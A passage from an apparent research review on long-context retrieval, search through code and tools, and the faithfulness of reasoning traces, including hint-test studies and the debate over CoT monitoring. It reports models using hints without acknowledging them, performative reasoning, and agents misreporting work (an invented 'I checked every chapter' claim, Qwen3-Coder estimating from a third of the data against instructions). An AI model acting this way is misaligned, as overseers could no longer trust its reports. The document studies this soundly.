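| RULER, 128K | 66.8 | 82.9 | 42.2 | 66.4 |

The training problems included sums followed by lookups, so the first two rows measure performance on a task the models had practised. RULER is a better test of the general skill, and there the trained Qwen model slightly outdid the 14B LoongRL model, which averaged 91.9. No training text was longer than 10,000 tokens, so what the models learned also works on much longer texts. The Llama model did worse at 96,000 tokens and beyond, where it also opened recall spans less often.

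Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to stop and quote, not from the restriction. Whitecross and Rahimi also trained a Qwen model that used recall spans but could write anything in them. Over all lengths, this unrestricted model got 72.1% on sums followed by lookups, compared with 92.8% for the restricted model, and averaged 92.0 on RULER, 0.8 points lower. On ordinary questions whose evidence is in a single document, the unrestricted model did better, with 69.5% compared with 63.4%. Exact quotation is evidently most useful when the answer is an exact string.

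A verbatim quotation can still be irrelevant or misleading. When the LoongRL model answered a question about Gary L. Bennett's space missions, it quoted passages about Viking and Cassini-Huygens, which weren't among his missions. A recall span would have allowed both quotations. A model can also end a span at any point, so it could quote "Lift C failed" from a sentence that begins "Nobody could confirm that".

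In an extreme case from Fang and colleagues, a Qwen3.5 model had to find the three most frequent words in a long text of made-up words. Its trace overlapped with the prompt by 97.6%, and it used up all 16,384 tokens without reaching an answer.

### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

A long document can also change how a model reasons, even when the document has nothing to do with the problem. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same problems under four conditions. The problem came alone, together with a second problem in the same message, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare labelled as old data, or after an earlier, unrelated problem in the same conversation. The table gives each model's accuracy on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems that came alone. For the other conditions, it gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the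 change in the length of the trace in brackets:

| Model | Accuracy alone | With a second problem | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | −12.1 (−30%) | −6.7 (−43%) | −7.5 (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | −19.9 (−39%) | −5.7 (−32%) | −1.7 (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | −9.8 (−28%) | −9.8 (−51%) | −4.5 (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | −15.8 (−41%) | −2.5 (−14%) | −0.3 (−6%) |
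| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | −9.8 (−34%) | −4.0 (−21%) | −2.0 (+3%) |

Accuracy fell in all fifteen comparisons, and the traces got shorter in all but one. The amount a trace shrank was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Gemini 3 Flash's traces shrank the most, by 74%, on hard science questions that followed an earlier question, but its accuracy dropped by less than one point. When the same questions came after text by Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b's traces shrank by 66% and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In two models examined more closely, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

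Irrelevant text before a problem shortens reasoning mostly by reducing checking. On a set of 500 easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 3,421 tokens when the problem came alone and 2,375 when irrelevant text came first. It reached its first candidate answer after 797 and 698 tokens respectively, so about 90% of the reduction came after that point.

A check might be shorter because the solution is cleaner, so Rodionov and colleagues held the solution fixed. They took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare before the problem. Without Shakespeare, the model ended its reasoning within the 64 new tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so in 46%, and the share of continuations containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%. The model also gave its own unfinished traces higher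 confidence ratings when the irrelevant text was there, though the reasoning was the same.

Forcing a recheck recovers only part of the lost accuracy while the irrelevant text remains in place. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the traces Gemma 4 31B wrote after Shakespeare text, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed the Shakespeare before the recheck, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to its 72.7% on the problems alone. Fine-tuning a small Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text brought its traces back to nearly full length, but its accuracy still fell when such text was present.

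Rodionov and colleagues used self-contained problems and didn't test searches. If the effect carries over to searches, a trace may end without a recheck because the document is long, and the model's confidence in its result is a poor guide to whether a recheck was needed.

Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare so that a model could dismiss it at once, but text that looks relevant may have a different effect. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) also used distractors written to resemble each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 over eleven test sets without distractors, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chats and 48.0 with the tailored distractors. With distractors present, longer traces were less accurate, and models attended disproportionately to the distractors, especially when they answered wrongly. These models may have checked too little in some cases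 and reasoned too much about the wrong material in others.

### Reasoning that goes through the documents

An earlier study found that long reasoning helps models use a long context. Wang, Li and Zeng (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, tested four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each question came with 10 to 80 documents, of which one contained the answer and the rest were distractors on similar topics. The researchers compared the distilled models with the models they were made from, which either answered directly or followed an instruction to think step by step:

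| Original model | Direct, 10 documents | Distilled, 10 documents | Direct, 80 documents | Step by step, 80 documents | Distilled, 80 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 62.9% | 47.1% | 30.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.1% | 70.5% | 48.2% | 51.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.6% | 73.4% | 55.5% | 50.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.4% | 83.4% | 71.5% | 69.3% | 76.3% |

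With 80 documents, all four distilled models scored 2 to 13 points higher than the originals. Stored knowledge doesn't explain the gain, since three of the four did clearly worse than the originals when answering without any documents. The distilled models were also less affected by the position of the right document, whereas the originals did best when it was near the beginning or end.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of distillation. Three of the four original models were base models, so some of the gain may come simply from further training. The fourth, Llama-3.3-70B, was not a base model, and its distilled version gained 4.8 points with 80 documents.

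Whitecross and Rahimi also tested one of the distilled models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain lookups, scoring 61% compared with 81% in the shorter prompts. Distillation therefore looks like an improvement in using long texts when the distilled model is compared with a base model, but it can look like a loss when the comparison is with an instruction-trained model. The tasks also differ, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

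The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. In one example from Wang, Li and Zeng, the model is asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The trace goes through the documents one by one, finds Wilhelm Röntgen, and compares the year and prize money given in other documents. This kind of reasoning repeats the evidence in the recent text, so the model has less need to find it again, whereas solving an equation doesn't repeat any evidence. The answers were also short names and facts in ordinary prose, which are easier to reproduce than random strings. Wang, Li and Zeng used only questions that one document can answer, so their results don't cover cases where reasoning about one passage determines which passage to look for next.

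### Larger models

Thinking can lower retrieval scores in larger models too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives RULER results for six models, all of which had lower average scores in thinking mode. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 95.0 to 92.2 on average and from 90.6 to 86.0 at 128,000 tokens. Most RULER tasks involve finding something the prompt already identifies, so a reasoning trace adds little. However, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher with thinking at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

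Reproducing a passage from a very long text is no longer generally difficult for the strongest recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a version of MRCR with eight near-identical items, the model scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are each model's best scores across all levels of reasoning effort, so they don't show whether more reasoning helped or hurt.

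In MRCR, the prompt also specifies which item to reproduce, so the model doesn't have to solve an unrelated problem before it knows what to look for. Whitecross and Rahimi have paired tasks that would directly test the effect of having to solve such a problem first, but they ran the tasks only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

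## Searches carried out through code and tools

In most of the experiments so far, the whole document was in the model's context window, and researchers needed access to the model's internals to find out which parts it used. Other systems keep the document outside the context window, and the model searches it by writing commands. A program runs each command and adds the output to the model's context. This leaves a partial record of the search, because only the lines that a command returns reach the model.

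### A document stored as a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, developed a general version of this idea. They put the document into a Python session as a variable, which is a piece of stored data with a name. A root model then works in a loop:

1. The root model receives the question and a few facts about the document, such as its length, but not the document itself.
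2. It writes code that prints part of the document, searches it for a pattern or cuts it into chunks.
3. The session runs the code, keeps any results in further variables, and returns a shortened version of what the code printed.
4. The code can also send any piece of text to a language model with a question about it. This is a sub-call.
5. The loop continues until the root model writes a final answer or names the variable that holds it.

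The design is recursive because a model calls models on parts of its input. In some versions, the called model gets its own session and can make further calls.

### One search through 1,000 documents

In one published run, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant held for the thirteenth anniversary of a township's yearly celebration. The question describes the celebration as named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment. The evidence was somewhere in 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what fits in GPT-5's context window.

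GPT-5 began by writing a search function and running it on nine keywords. For each keyword, the function returned up to five matches, with 400 characters of text on either side. The keywords included "beauty pageant", which comes from the question, and "dinengdeng", "bagoong" and "La Union", which don't. GPT-5 had evidently guessed from its own knowledge that the stew was Filipino.

A match in the seventh document looked promising, so GPT-5 made a sub-call to look for the answer there. The sub-call returned Maria Dalmacio as the probable winner.

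GPT-5 then made two more sub-calls to confirm this. In the first, it sent the whole article and asked for the year, the anniversary, the pageant and the winner's full name. The reply gave 2017, confirmed that it was the thirteenth year, and named Maria Camille Dalmacio as Miss Agoo 2017. The second sub-call received only that reply and removed the middle name. GPT-5 correctly answered "Maria Dalmacio". The run cost about eight cents.

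The code shows that one of the two confirming calls was given the article to reread, while the other only cleaned up the name. A written "let me recheck" would not show this difference.

The code also shows that GPT-5 saw at most 36,000 characters of keyword matches, roughly a thousandth of the text, although its instructions were to look through the entire text before answering. The function went through the documents in order and stopped at the fifth match, so a search for a common word like "festival" probably ended within the first few documents. It also ignored capitalization and word boundaries, so "Miss" matches "mission" and "Agoo" matches "lagoon".

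### Strategies, scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues observed several recurring strategies. Models usually looked at a small sample of the text first. They then filtered it with patterns, often using words they knew from elsewhere, or split it into chunks and made a sub-call on each. For long answers, they collected partial results in variables and joined them with code.

Some of this comes from the instructions, which encourage sub-calls and include worked examples of chunking. The researchers varied these examples on OOLONG questions and found that even unrelated examples improved both the first attempt at dividing up the task and the final score.

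The table gives GPT-5's scores, with the average cost per question in brackets. Sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Task | Length in tokens | Reading directly | Code without sub-calls | Code with sub-calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a code repository | 23K–4.2M | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | 6M–11M | 0.0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
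| OOLONG, trivia questions | 131K | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32K | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The first two rows mostly show that a model can't read text that doesn't fit in its context window. The BrowseComp-Plus collections never fit, and the code repositories sometimes didn't.

The OOLONG row is a fairer comparison, but it covers only 50 questions, so the 12-point gain amounts to about six of them. Code without sub-calls did worse here than direct reading. The model had to label questions by keyword, which is a poor guide to whether a question asks for a person or a place.

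In OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to list every pair of users who meet some condition. The gap between using code and reading directly is too large to be chance, even with only 20 questions, but part of it probably comes from writing the answer rather than from the search. A program can print thousands of pairs in an instant, while a model reading directly has to write them token by token.

The median run with sub-calls cost less than the median direct reading, but the average was higher because a few runs were very long. On OOLONG, the standard deviation of the cost was $0.85, twice the average.

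### An answer built and then abandoned

Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, often made far more sub-calls than GPT-5. On simple tasks, it made hundreds or thousands where GPT-5 made about ten, even though Qwen3-Coder's instructions included an extra warning about the cost.

In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder sent the lines to another model in batches of 100 for labelling. It used the labels to select 131 users, then used a program to form all 8,515 possible pairs of them. The complete list was then in a variable, ready to return.

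Qwen3-Coder tried to return its stored list of pairs, but not in a way the system accepted. It then printed the first and last pairs, computed statistics as a check, and started again from the labelling. It rebuilt the answer five times. When the system prompted it for an answer, it wrote a new one instead of returning the stored list, and the new answer was wrong. The run cost $1.12, more than three times GPT-5's average for this task.

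Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instructions didn't suit this model and that it had no training in this way of working. Whatever the cause, the answer may not come from the work in the log, even when that work is sensible. A reader can trace the answer back through the code that produced it when a run returns a variable, but not when the model types the answer itself.

### Coding agents that search with patterns

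General-purpose coding agents, models that write and run commands to work on software, can search documents in much the same way. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5, a folder of text files and a question, and let it choose its method. The table compares its scores on samples of 200 questions with those of GPT-5 reading the text. The first row shows the scores that *Recursive Agent Harnesses* lists.

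| Test | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 reading | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OOLONG, synthetic | 536K | 59.2 | 71.8 |
| OOLONG, transcripts | 385K | 22.5 | 33.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 188K | 61.0 | 61.5 |

GPT-5 read texts longer than 200,000 tokens in overlapping sections and then combined its answers, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The half-point difference on LongBench v2, which tests comprehension more than counting, amounts to one question.

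Codex scored highest on the full BrowseComp-Plus collection of 100,000 documents, with 88.5%. GPT-5 scored 72.5% with a conventional search tool, which ranks documents by their similarity to a query. Giving Codex such a tool as well lowered its score to 84.0% or 78.5%, depending on the tool. Codex then ran fewer searches of its own, and Cao and colleagues suspect that it missed material that the tool ranked too low.

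In the logged runs, Codex averaged 18.5 pattern searches per question and extracted chosen lines 4.5 times when each document was in its own file. When all the documents were in one large file, it averaged 31 searches and extracted lines only 0.6 times. It answered 83% of these 100 questions correctly with the single file, compared with 89% with separate files.

One published run shows why the code matters more than a description of it. The task was to find the user with the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 pairs of sentences. Codex wrote a function that labelled a pair a contradiction if the second sentence contained "no", "not" or "never". It looked at the results, added patterns such as "only one", and named a user. The published pattern also matches the "no" in "know" and "north", and Codex didn't compare the meanings of the two sentences, whereas DeepSeek-R1 did in its trace.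 A summary could accurately say that Codex classified all 1,772 pairs and leave out both of these facts.

Newer models also do well with this approach. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read files selectively on seven benchmarks. Compared with reading the full text, this changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40 percentage points for Opus and by +1 to +31 for Sol. The researchers estimated that it also made the tasks at least four times cheaper. Some of the texts were longer than Opus's context window of 200,000 tokens, which may explain its largest gains. The benchmarks didn't include OOLONG, where nearly every line needs a judgement.

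Belcak and colleagues found that the length of the model's working text stayed in about the same range for most tasks, however long the document was. A model that works this way sees a smaller share of longer documents. It may still answer correctly, but any claim to have read everything becomes less plausible.

### "I checked every chapter"

The program that runs the commands can keep the log, so the log's accuracy doesn't depend on how well the model describes its own work. Suppose a lift manual has twelve chapters, in files named ch01.txt to ch12.txt, and the question is which chapters mention brake fluid. In this invented example, the model runs one command:

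    grep -c "brake fluid" ch0*.txt

The program grep finds lines that contain a pattern, and its -c option counts them in each file. The output lists nine files, with three matching lines in chapter 2, one in chapter 7 and none in the others. The model then writes, "I checked every chapter. Only chapters 2 and 7 mention brake fluid."

If the log is complete, the first sentence is false. The pattern "ch0*.txt" matches only files whose names begin with "ch0", so the search left out chapters 10, 11 and 12. A reader can see this without knowing anything about the model's internals. If the model had read the manual directly, the same sentence would be very hard to refute.

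Searching all twelve files would make the first sentence true in a limited sense, since the log would show only that no other file had "brake fluid" on a single line. Chapter 11 could still discuss "hydraulic fluid", or the phrase could be split between two lines. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains models to search this way, notes that spelling variations can prevent a match. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that text converted from PDF files often contains artefacts that make simple pattern matching much less reliable. A search with no matches is therefore weak evidence that a document doesn't cover a subject.

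A search can also match a passage that never reaches the model. The models in *GrepSeek* consistently keep only the first few lines of search output, which lists matches in file order rather than by relevance. An important passage near the end of a collection may therefore match the pattern but be cut. A reader needs the output as well as the command to know which passages the model received.

One of Qwen3-Coder's runs closely resembles the invented case. The task was to determine whether one label was more common than another among 3,182 trivia questions, and the prompt included an instruction not to estimate. Qwen3-Coder wrote a loop that stops after about 1,000 questions, with a comment that this was for better accuracy. It made 382 sub-calls in this step and gave the right answer. That answer was an estimate from less than a third of the questions, but this is visible only in the code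 because the required answer format had no place to mention it.

The comment in that code is also narration, and so is any fixed message that a script prints. A script could print "all chapters checked" without opening a file, so its output is evidence only when read together with the code that produced it.

Sub-calls put a different limit on what a log can establish. The log records that a model received 100 lines and returned 100 labels, but how the model chose the label for line 60 is as hidden as it would be if the model had read the document directly.

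Logs also allow researchers to compare many searches at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, measure what they call coverage. If D is the set of documents that an answer rests on, and M is the subset that appears anywhere in the log, then

coverage = |M| / |D|.

If an answer depends on five documents and four of them appear in the log, coverage is 0.8. Localization measures how efficiently the search narrows to a short, useful passage within those documents.

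On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69% with a conventional search tool and 80% with pattern matching and other terminal commands, at about 30% lower cost. The commands often gave better results even when the conventional tool had already found some or all of the evidence, because the model could search within a document and check details. The measures suggest that finding more of the right documents wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Researchers would have had trouble separating these two explanations using only the written reasoning.

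### Searching for an answer already given

Logs are less informative about why a model searched. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer biomedical questions using a search tool that covered 16 million scientific abstracts. The model wrote some reasoning and then a query, and the system inserted the retrieved documents into the trace. As in LoongRL, the reward depended only on the answer. The 7B model scored 51.0% on the test questions. Without this training, the same model scored 36.5% when given search results for each question.

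The researchers read traces from several stages of training. Early traces varied more, but with more training one routine became much more common, in which the model extracts keywords from the question, combines them into a query, and summarises the results in a conclusion. They suspect this happened because all the questions ask for a single fact, and the routine works for most of those. They didn't publish counts, so it is unclear how common the routine became.

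In other traces, models searched for answers they already had. They could answer 15–30% of the questions from memory, depending on model size and the test. When asked which brain region releases certain hormones that act on the heart, one model wrote that the hypothalamus plays a key role in regulating the heart and circulation. It then said it would verify this, ran a search, and answered "hypothalamus".

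This differs from the counting traces in which a model reported "multiple checks" without showing any, because here the search took place. But we can't tell from the log whether it served as a check. The query starts with words from the question, "brain region nuclei responsible for", and a model with no answer in mind could have written the same query. The reward also didn't penalise unnecessary searches, so the model could have learned to search every time, and "let me verify this" may just be how it introduces a search when it has already written an answer.

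The models' behavior after the search doesn't settle the matter either, because they tended to answer as soon as the documents arrived, with very little reasoning about their contents. *PaperSearchQA* suggests that single facts may be easy enough to pick out without written reasoning, or that training improved the models' reading. The models may also have paid little attention to the documents when they already had an answer. Under all three explanations, the log would contain a query, then some documents, then a correct answer.

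To test whether such a search works as a check, researchers could replace the returned documents with ones that support a different answer. They could then compare how often the model adopts that answer when it has already stated its own and when it hasn't. If it almost never did so after stating its own, the search shouldn't be called verification.

Sometimes the action itself gives better evidence of its purpose. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, Codex was looking for a professional gamer born between 2000 and 2010. Once it had a candidate, it opened a specific file and found that the player was born in 2002. The file could have ruled the candidate out by giving a date outside that range. Opening it therefore looks much more like a check than a general search on the question's words would, though the log doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different date.

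## Hidden influences on the answer, and traces handed back to the model

A command log shows which text reached a model, but not which part of that text determined the answer. In the lift-log example, the model could still have taken the number from the annual summary at the end, even if its trace describes a count. Researchers usually test for such hidden influences with exam questions, which are short and have a fixed set of answers.

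### The hint test

The researcher puts a multiple-choice question to a model twice. The second time, the prompt also contains a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model answers A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the trace mentions the hint. The acknowledgement rate is

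(changed answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted one).

Suppose a model answers 500 questions. With the hint, it repeats its earlier answer on 360, switches to the hinted answer on 120, and switches to some other answer on 20. Only the 120 switches to the hinted answer count toward the rate, so if the model mentions the professor in 90 of those traces, the rate is 90/120 = 75%. Some of these switches may be unrelated to the hint, because models sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. If 12 of them are chance switches, and the model doesn't mention the professor in any of those 12 traces, the rate for the answers that the hint changed is 90/108 = 83%.

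The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). In one version, the researchers rearranged the options in the prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the method. If a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, a feature of the question that appears in none of the traces shouldn't change the answer.

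Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When Anthropic trained models in a setting that rewarded using the hints, the models learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

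These rates are low, but Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Five kinds of hint added text to the prompt. They changed 10,276 answers in about 30,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and a second method combined a search for phrases with a vote by three other models:

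| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by second method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
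| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Based on Sonnet's classifications, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

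The lowest rate in the table is probably too low because it includes answers that switched by chance. A sixth kind of hint, which added no text and only moved the target answer to the first position, changed 186 of about 6,000 answers. This gives a rough estimate of how often a model switches to the target answer by chance. If 186 of the 650 answers in the first row were also chance switches, and none of their traces mentioned the earlier conversation, the rate for the rest would be 50% rather than 35.5%.

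All of these hints point to wrong answers, which may also affect how often a model acknowledges them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct annual summary in the lift log would be a helpful hint.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two columns of percentages differ because the methods measure different things. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compares the methods case by case. Many of the disagreements are over traces in which the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts the mention of the professor as an acknowledgement. Sonnet doesn't, because the trace presents the professor's opinion as incidental. For the professor hint, the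 second method counted 883 cases as acknowledged that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet counted 2 that the second method did not.

Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's is the better measure of faithfulness. These models had given a different answer without the hint, so a trace containing "I also arrive at B" mentions the professor's opinion but probably misstates its effect on the answer.

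The choice of method also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the second method but seventh by Sonnet's, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Trace length may also distort the results. The three voting models saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, or about 1,000 tokens, and most models' median trace was longer than that. In a 20,000-token search trace, they would have judged little beyond the opening plan.

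Readers who see only the final answer learn much less about hints. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and the answers separately for keywords, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the keywords appear | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with keywords in 93% of its traces and none of its 819 answers. Young suggests that rewards for correct answers may teach models to leave the hint out of the visible reply. Part of the gap may simply reflect length, since a reply to a multiple-choice question can be very short and omit nearly everything in the trace. The keywords also include common words such as "consistent" and "source", which a long trace may well contain for other reasons.

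### Answers that come before the reasoning

A hint test reveals that something influenced the answer, but not when the model settled on it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B through their traces to find out. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

1. A *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, made a prediction from the states up to that point.
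2. The model had to answer immediately, without finishing its trace.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to that point and named an answer if the text already indicated one.

If the first two methods give the final answer long before the third can, the model could already answer but is still writing as though the question were open. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

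Boppana and colleagues found a lot of performative reasoning on MMLU, where most questions need only recall. The probe and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while Gemini caught up only later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers also measured the difference between how the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy changed over the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's reasoning seems to have been partly performative even on hard questions.

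One MMLU question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in R1's final answer was above 90% before the first step and never changed. But on a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that is right for an older version of the language. At step 38, R1 noted that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

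The rest of a trace on an easy question also seems to add little accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues' evidence on rechecking is more mixed. They compared 215 of R1's MMLU traces, in which the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, with 307 in which it didn't. Steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of the confident traces and 4.5% of the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such steps reflect real uncertainty. That is evidently true in part, but R1 also wrote these steps when the probe's confidence stayed high. The steps also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" in a trace is weak evidence that the model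 was unsure.

### The case for traces

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It agrees that readers can't take everything in a trace at face value. But developers can monitor a model without seeing every influence on every answer, as long as its traces contain enough information to notice problems. METR's experiments suggest that they might.

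The argument depends on how hard the task is. Adopting a professor's answer takes no intermediate steps, so a model can do it without mentioning it. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to put its intermediate results in the trace, where a reader can find them. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA Diamond fits this argument, as does a comparison of R1 with smaller models trained on its traces. On the same MMLU questions, the probe was less accurate early in the smaller models' traces, and its lead over Gemini there was also smaller.

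Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

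Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can change the answer by influencing what the model writes in its trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write more favourably about option C, which might then lead it to answer C. This weakens the inference from the rearranged options, because the unmentioned pattern of letters could still have affected the answer through the written reasoning.

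Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a risk. Their own standard requires that each step matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, that the trace include every critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. They don't require a trace to describe every internal computation, so the dispute is mainly about which omissions are serious. For someone auditing a search, a shortcut missing from the trace is serious even if the trace contributed to the answer, because the auditor should have examined that shortcut.

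Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though at relatively low rates. Sometimes a model makes an error in one step and later uses the right value without mentioning the correction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds 13, the correct length, to the other two sides. In a search trace, the equivalent would be a running total that changes from 16 to 13 without explanation, which a reader could at least see by following the numbers.

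### Thinking aloud

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares reasoning traces to people thinking out loud. In both cases, the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. He writes that thinking aloud often but not always gives some insight into how people reason, and that one might hope for the same from models. But a model's trace can be wrong about the internal process and probably omits much of it.

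Chalmers adds that a chain of thought has no role in a system that doesn't use it to reason, so there is even less reason to expect it to match what happened inside. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, much as a lookup table would, while other parts did the exact calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Because that explanation came after the answer, it can't have contributed to it, and it is closer to an interview about a finished task than to thinking aloud.

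Psychologists have had to work out which spoken reports to trust. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on Ericsson and Simon's distinction between reporting information and explaining a process. People can report information accurately but explain a process wrongly, and they can be very confident in a wrong report.

A search trace can contain both lines that give information, such as "Lift F failed its brake test", and lines that describe a process, such as "I went through the log section by section". The counting experiments tested only lines that name a record.

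The comparison with people is limited because people who think aloud can also reason silently between remarks and remember those thoughts. A model has only the text so far and the internal states stored with it, so a line in a trace is part of what the model works from, even if it describes the work incorrectly.

### From exam questions to documents

The acknowledgement rates don't transfer directly to document search. A leaked answer key is not a proper reason for an exam answer, so mentioning it is a kind of admission. But nearly everything in a document is legitimate evidence. A model can legitimately use the annual summary, and that may even be sensible. The trace is misleading only if it describes the number as the result of a count that didn't produce it.

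Finding one planted fact is most like answering the easy exam questions, so much of the trace may be performative. METR's argument applies better to counting scattered records, where erasing the trace ruined the totals in Shan and colleagues' tests. It applies poorly to counting identical items, where many answers didn't follow from the visible count.

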